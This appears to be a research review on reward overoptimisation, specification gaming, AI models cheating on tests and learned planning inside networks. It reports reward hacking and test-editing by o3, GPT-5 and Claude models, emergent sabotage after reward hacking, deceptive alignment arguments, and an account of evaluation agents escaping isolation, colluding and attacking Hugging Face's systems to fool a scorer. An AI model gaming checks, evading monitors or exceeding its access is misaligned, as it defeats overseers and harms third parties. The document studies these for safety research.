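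The count of five failures out of nine depends on how Pan and colleagues defined capability and true reward. One of the Riverraid proxies gave too little weight to smooth flying. With this proxy, the true reward didn't fall when they enlarged the network, but it rose and then fell when they trained the agent for longer. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Many doctors would consider this a success, but Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because they had defined the true objective as low cost for a patient with little money, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

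### How often does true reward fall?

Pan and colleagues chose the flaws in their proxies, so their results don't show how common such falls are. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated their cases at random instead. For small artificial worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, they drew pairs of unrelated rewards and treated one of each pair as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make proxies ranging from nearly perfect to useless, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

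This gave 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of cases the true reward rose and then fell. The figure includes every fall, however small, and would change with a different mixture of worlds or rewards. Designers also don't choose proxies by blending in random numbers, so the figure isn't the probability that a real proxy will fail. It does suggest that the rise and fall is common but not inevitable.

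Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward then corresponds to a direction, the change in those frequencies that increases it fastest. Suppose the designers know that the directions of the proxy and the true reward are at most 30° apart. Training begins by moving straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward. Eventually it reaches a limit, for example because an action's frequency can't drop below zero, and must continue at an angle to the proxy's direction. The true reward can't fall as long as that angle is 60° or less, because the angle to the true reward's direction is then at most 90°. At 60°, a given change in behaviour raises the proxy half as much as it did at the start, so the rule is to stop when it raises the proxy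 by less than that.

In the same experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within 30° of the proxy could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It also needs a correct limit on the angle. If the designers think the proxy is better than it is, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

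### Curves from newer methods and models

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this doesn't prevent overoptimisation. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

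Optimisation can also act on a model's prompt. Wahi describes a production system in which revising the prompt raised the pass rate given by an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. This is a single before-and-after comparison rather than a curve, and true performance stayed flat instead of falling.

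Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern in how the constants changed with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to this question with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave them up to 300,000 comparisons.

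They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. While K is small, more optimisation brings more gain. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further improvement. Because the logarithm grows slowly, extra data buys little. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the largest possible gain by only about 25%.

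The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, and it held for both best-of-n and a second method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. Its curve levels off, which can help a developer decide how much optimisation a dataset supports. But because the curve never falls, the formula can't predict how much damage further optimisation would do.

Smaller proxies gave less orderly results. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the use of best-of-n to choose answers when a model is in use. They drew 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong.

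The gold score's rise and fall was clearer with wrong labels and with less data. But with some proxies, the score fell from the first extra draw. With a few, it was flat or falling at first and then rose at large n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on more data may show its errors sooner, so the decline begins at once. More data therefore doesn't guarantee a later peak, at least for proxies this small.

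The four possible courses for true quality rest on a theorem that the best-of-n curve for any bounded true reward changes direction at most once. The theorem needs some further condition, because a curve can change direction twice. Suppose the proxy ranks all the answers, and the bottom 50% are bad, the next 40% good, the next 9.9% bad and the top 0.1% good. A single draw gives a good answer 40% of the time, best-of-three 61%, best-of-50 only 5%, and best-of-3,000 about 95%. A developer who finds one peak therefore can't assume that a much stronger search would do worse.

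Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by collecting a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculating where the true score peaks. The true scores have to come from human judges or a model the developer trusts more than the proxy. A developer who later changes the proxy, the starting model or the search method would have to repeat the calibration, because any of these changes can affect where the peak comes or how high it is.

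## Do current AI systems exploit the way they are scored?

Researchers built most of the flawed scores described so far to study them. Programs have also exploited scores that their designers meant to work. An early case is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its own search. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic quickly reached 999, almost the highest score possible, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat couldn't see at first why it scored so well.

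Lenat had trouble preventing this because Eurisko's rules could change the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where no rule could alter it.

Since 2018, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and her colleagues have kept a public catalogue of AI systems that exploit the way they are scored, which they call specification gaming. In one entry, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and circled there hitting them instead of finishing the race. On average it scored about 20% more than human players. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) retells a case from 1998, in which an evolved program for landing aircraft called for a force so large that the number overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and came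 out as zero, which earned a perfect score.

A catalogue of this kind can't show how often systems exploit their scoring, because it contains only the cases that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. The programs in it also had no representation of what their designers wanted; the CoastRunners program, for example, had no concept of a race. Today's language models can usually explain what a task is for, and researchers can run them thousands of times and count how often they exploit the scoring.

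### How often o3 cheated

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cheated in tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks, o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

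METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already worked out for comparison, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that let the scoring code time it properly, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

METR suggests that models cheat more on RE-Bench because they can see the entire scoring function, though the tasks are also harder and the models work with different software. People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

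These rates are probably too low. METR looked for suspicious runs by checking unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checking high scores turned up three genuine cases. The reading model found four, including two of those three. If it catches two thirds of all cases, there were about six in total, one more than the five METR knew of. This estimate rests on very few cases and assumes that the two methods miss different ones. Both could miss subtle cheating that scores only moderately well.

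### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Somebody normally has to read the code to tell a cheat from a clever solution. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making honest success impossible. They took two existing sets of programming problems with automatic tests and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 when the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 2 and 3 for the same input. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests, so any run that passed the tests had violated the instructions.

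LiveCodeBench supplied 103 short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 repairs to real software projects. With the one-off tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible repairs but only three of the 103 short problems (2.9%). More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models passed the tests in several ways. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, counted the test's calls to a function so as to return a different answer the second time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

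Wording and working conditions changed the rates enormously, as these results for the conflicting tests show:

| Problems | Conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Short | Strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Repairs | Strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Repairs | Strict, with a way to stop and ask for a human | 9% | 12% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Giving the model a specific phrase that ended the run at once and handed the problem to a person reduced cheating on the repairs much further. The reduction was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models. When Zhong and colleagues let models try again after a failure, the average pass rate on the original repairs rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the conflicting version also rose, from 33% to 38%.

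These figures describe what models do when they can't succeed honestly. They don't mean that GPT-5 cheats on half of all software repairs, since most real tasks have a solution.

### Exploiting a score or misreading a task

A model that passes an impossible test may have exploited the score or misunderstood what the user wanted. Programmers often treat the tests as the best statement of what a program should do, because written descriptions go out of date. If one test contradicts the description, a model could reasonably guess that the test is right. The loosest instructions made this guess easier by telling the model to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. But GPT-5 and o3 still had cheating rates above 85% when the instructions no longer told them to pass all the tests.

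Passing the conflicting tests is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because nobody wants a function that returns 2 the first time and 3 the second time for the same input. GPT-5 passed these tests on 54% of the repair tasks, compared with 76% for the one-off tests. Honest misreading of the one-off tests may explain part of the difference, but the conflicting tests may also be harder to cheat.

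A model can clearly break its instructions without trying to deceive anyone. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given a test based on a false claim about how the Python programming language copies objects. It corrected the test and left a comment explaining why. Zhong and colleagues counted this as cheating because the model had been told not to change the tests, but the correction was right and anyone reading the code could see it. In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using two outdated settings. Its code still gave priority to one of them, as a faulty test required, and the model said that this preserved compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this explanation was an excuse or a mistake, and an AI monitor accepted it as legitimate.

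METR also had difficulty deciding what counted as cheating. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to programming-contest questions, wrongly assuming that METR had left them accessible. METR counted this as cheating because it seemed to be a habit learned in training, but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating at all. It excluded another task from its count because the models might simply have forgotten a rule.

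### Does the model know the act is unwanted?

After o3 had planned the fake graphics-chip program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. So the same model can produce both kinds of case, depending on the task.

An answer given afterwards shows that the model can recognise the plan as unwanted when asked, but not that this recognition played any part when it made the plan. The reasoning the model writes while it works is better evidence. METR arranged for OpenAI to run a classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, including the reasoning that METR couldn't normally see. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that the reasoning discussed the cheating in much the same terms as the visible output did.

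Clearer instructions did not stop o3 from cheating in a test by METR, which suggests that the model wasn't cheating only because it had misunderstood the task. METR added four different instructions to one task and ran each 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces some of the results. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When METR told it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19. The increase could easily be chance, but the instruction plainly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

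Strict instructions worked much better on the short problems in ImpossibleBench, possibly because they told the model to stop and report the faulty test, whereas METR mostly told o3 what not to do. Even with these instructions, o3 cheated on a third of those problems.

METR notes that its tests give no reward, so models gain nothing by cheating on them. It takes the cheating as evidence of what earned reward in training, where the tasks were probably similar. These tests can't establish whether such a model has an internal goal of scoring high or has only learned habits that used to produce high scores.

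### A measurement that cheating spoiled

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR (2026) detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

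The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below half, so how METR counts cheating determines whether the model's time horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks. Few tasks are this long, so a handful of runs can change the estimate a lot. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

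METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes the figure too low if the model could have solved the task honestly but cheated because that was easier. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the general trend, and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. A company needs to know what a model can do to decide whether it is safe to release, and here the best-known test could not produce a usable figure.

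### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether cheating stays confined to the tasks where a model learned it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew to be vulnerable to cheating, taken from Anthropic's own training runs. One trick was to make the program exit with the signal for success before it could fail any test.

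The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave more on tests for other kinds of misconduct, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about seeming safe while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

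Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did safety training on a wider range of situations. A third remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that cheating against instructions leads a model to treat itself as the kind of system that misbehaves, and that giving it permission prevents this.

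That explanation is plausible but hard to test directly. The remedy's success suggests that the spread depends on what the cheating means in context as well as on the reward for it. The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark asks a model to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that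 hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and another model, Sol, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Both were running with reduced safeguards.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom worked for METR and one for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the agents' motives. They found that the benchmark, like ImpossibleBench, included impossible tasks, though by accident. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so discovered that they could exchange messages with other agents. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

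Within four hours of setting up their main message board, the agents could work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, grew out of that effort.

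Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer or its source code, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. They themselves thought the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding the scorer and less interested in stealing answers.

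The agents attacked another company to get past a check of the transcripts that they had wrongly inferred from a paper. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, and the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out, so the attack gained them nothing, not even a higher score. A developer who adds a stricter check, hoping that a machine will then fail honestly, may find that the machine attacks the check instead.

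The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and unethical, so a misreading of the task doesn't explain their behaviour. Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded, which doesn't fit the simplest picture of a machine maximising its own score. A researcher the investigators interviewed said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why some ended their runs, but the investigation didn't cover training.

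One of the investigators later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. A reader replied that the explanation might simply be that a system trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. This is the argument about instrumental goals, and the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials fit it well.

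The agents also faked the recorded output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, though every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. The evidence for this is limited, because the investigators had six days on site and relied on Sol, one of the models involved, to read transcripts that were too long for people to read in full. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

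### Can developers patch each case?

Most known cases did little harm, and developers usually fixed them. In 2025 METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)". Marklund and colleagues, who expect catastrophe from sufficiently capable systems, agree that most published examples are benign and that changing the objective typically solves the problem. MIRI describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and developers trained new models on those models' answers, so the new models mentioned them too.

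Some fixes also take little effort. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench brought cheating close to zero, and giving GPT-5 a way to ask for help cut its cheating rate on the repair tasks by five sixths. These results do not suggest that cheating at present rates is unavoidable.

But a developer has to discover a problem before patching it, and a patch often prevents only one kind of exploit. Hiding the tests also made models worse at the ordinary versions of the problems. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance and stopped the editing, but models could still write code that recognised the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that such one-off patches are insufficient, because a system can exploit superficial features of its answers, shortcuts in its reasoning, the evaluator's weaknesses, or the tests and records themselves, and fixing one of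 these leaves the others available.

OpenAI had applied a patch shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had been leaving one another messages in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage that alerted the company. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the weakness it had found and switched to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the messages. It restarted testing on 7 July. According to Wijk and colleagues' timeline, agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours of the first new runs, using a route the fix hadn't closed.

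Cheating is also getting harder to detect. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems but only 42% to 65% on its repair tasks, which are closer to the work people give these models. When developers use such a monitor to punish cheating in training, the model can raise its reward either by not cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR cites work by OpenAI in which such training sometimes led to cleverer cheating that was harder to detect. METR recommends using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring code, without making the monitor's output part of the reward.

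The harm from this delay depends on what the machine can do before anyone notices. In the case of the goblins, the result was some odd prose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's account, that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers in July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its technical report, OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and says persistence, a quality developers want, can amplify misalignment.

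Patching therefore works well for systems whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but poorly for agents that can reach other people's computers. It also depends on the cheating staying visible. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so overt, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

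## Can a trained network contain a search that nobody wrote?

METR's tests could not determine whether a model that cheats has a goal of scoring high or only repeats habits that used to earn reward. The difference matters most in unfamiliar conditions, where a habit that no longer fits will usually fail but a search can find new ways to reach the same goal. If training has produced such a search, its goal may be one that the network's makers did not choose.

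In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how a trained network could contain a search that nobody wrote. They call the training procedure the base optimiser, and the reward or score it optimises the base objective. A trained network is a mesa-optimiser if it runs its own search, guided by an objective represented inside it. Nobody writes this objective, which they call the mesa-objective and others often call the inner objective. Training keeps whatever inner objective led to good scores, and that objective may have matched the reward only in the situations that came up during training.

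Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to show that one search can produce another with a different objective, though they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and in doing so produced brains that make plans. People use those brains to plan for food, comfort and company, and some decide not to have children.

### When training might favour a search

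Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a network that searches for moves. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a move for each. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search mainly in varied environments like chess, and they use a simple model to sketch why.

Suppose training has P bits of selection to spend, in the sense in which Ashby measured selection. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of selection for itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. Each situation then receives

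(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in all. The last term isn't divided by N because the network can aim its whole search at the situation it is in.

Suppose P = 1,000, and a search takes 200 bits to build and adds 20 bits in each situation. With five situations, training that puts everything into ready-made rules gives each situation 200 bits, while training that builds the search gives each 160 + 20 = 180, so the rules are better. With 100 situations, the rules give each 10 bits and the search gives each 8 + 20 = 28, so the search is better. The two are equal at ten situations. The model overstates the advantage of search, because real situations have a lot in common and one good rule can serve many of them.

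A bias towards simple solutions also favours search. A general method for solving mazes is shorter to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze, so training that favours short descriptions might find the method even if it uses only one maze. Memory also helps, because a network that can store intermediate results can search for longer.

Other conditions make a learned search less likely. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules. If programmers supply a search themselves, the network has less to gain by learning one. Training also usually improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

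### Why good behaviour doesn't identify the goal

Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things would act the same way in every training maze, so they would earn the same reward. They would act differently only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

More informative data doesn't always help. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the lamp earns the reward. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp on will both press as often as they can. Training scores what an agent does, so both get the same score and training doesn't select between them.

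Training may even favour the wrong goal because pursuing it takes less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, children learn to avoid it without that calculation. Similarly, an inner objective made of convenient proxies could leave a network more computing power for choosing its actions.

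Good behaviour would be even weaker evidence if the network had learned how its training works. A network with some other goal might then score well in order to keep training from changing that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and later writers often call it scheming. It applies the argument about instrumental goals to training itself. It requires much more than a mistaken goal, because the network must also be able to detect that it is in training and have a goal that concerns what happens afterwards.

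### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach, the agents still dealt with the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

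This is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. It differs from reward hacking in that the reward was correct and the agent scored badly.

A tester who only counted coins could have missed much of the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent collected coins in its path and went past others, and the paper suggests that its small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

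"Go right" and "go to the wall" both describe what the agent did in training. To test which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The system also contained a critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it, so the agent and the critic had learned different mistaken targets from the same training run.

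In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. Collecting keys had been a means to reward in training, but it had become a goal in itself.

Small changes to training made a large difference. When only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that coped with coins anywhere. Developers can make such changes once they notice that the coin is always at the end of the level. In a more complicated environment, they may not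 know which features to separate.

A set of rules for moving right and jumping over things would produce the same behaviour in the agent without any search. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### Looking for a search in a chess network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search that programmers wrote. The researchers removed that search and kept the network that proposes moves. This network processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability, yet it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

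In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

The network has a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the right move, the replaced activations had held information the network needed.

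Copying the square where White's second move would land had an average effect large enough to reduce the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding two squares that were bound to matter, the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential of the other 61 would have reduced it from 50% to only about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero was enough to lower the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or lower. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers.

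Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified where White's second move would land with 92% accuracy. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so most of the information must have come from what Leela had learned.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so the positions were not typical. They followed one line of play in each puzzle. This showed that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares different lines, which a search would have to do. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers several lines. How it did so varied greatly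 from one position to another.

### How a Sokoban agent makes its plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small maze until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a type of network that processes the board several times before each move. It is trained by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of what its moves will do.

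Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count such an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read from the agent's network, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have computed the answer alone. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

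When Bush and colleagues drew the results as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent first planned a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers then steered the agent's behaviour by altering the activations that encoded the plan. They also found that plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to do better with extra time to compute.

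Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar agent builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a grid of values laid over the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a certain direction. They erased what chosen channels had carried over from earlier moves and measured how many fewer puzzles the agent solved:

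| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

They also rewrote the values in the channels for box and agent movements to make the agent take a different action. This worked 88.1% of the time.

The network forms its plans using weights that extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace them. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to get the network, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

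This agent generates candidate routes and selects among them, so it carries out a search that nobody wrote. It is less clear whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser, because the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires an explicit objective. The agent selects routes largely through the strength of competing activations, and it is debatable whether that counts as an explicit objective.

### Planning in language models

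A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It could write most of a line of verse before looking for a rhyme, or pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, does. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it". They found internal activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", so the intervention changed the earlier words as well as the ending.

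*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that the ability to plan ahead grows with model size but remains short-range. The study tested open models from the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counted a model as planning only if the model internally represented a later word, and this representation both led it to produce the word and shaped the text before it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Larger models did better on simple tasks of this kind. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

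*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about a future word that a probe can find in a model and information that the model uses. Across three families of models, probes could read this information more easily at the end of a line in larger models. But the places where altering it changed the output depended on the model's size and design, and a strong signal did not guarantee that such a place existed.

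Two other studies found short plans. In small models, *ParaScopes* (2025) decoded information equivalent to five or more tokens (words or pieces of words) of future text. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that signs of planning in a Llama and a Qwen model weakened drastically for text further ahead. These signs grew stronger as the model wrote more, so some of what looks like planning may come from following a pattern the model has already begun.

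The limits in these studies apply to planning inside the network. Current models can also write out their reasoning before they act, so a model that can hold only a few words of a plan in its activations may still carry out a long search in text. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to correct itself in its written reasoning. Nobody programmed the search that led agents to attack Hugging Face either, but investigators could read much of it in the transcripts.

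### A plan is not a lasting goal

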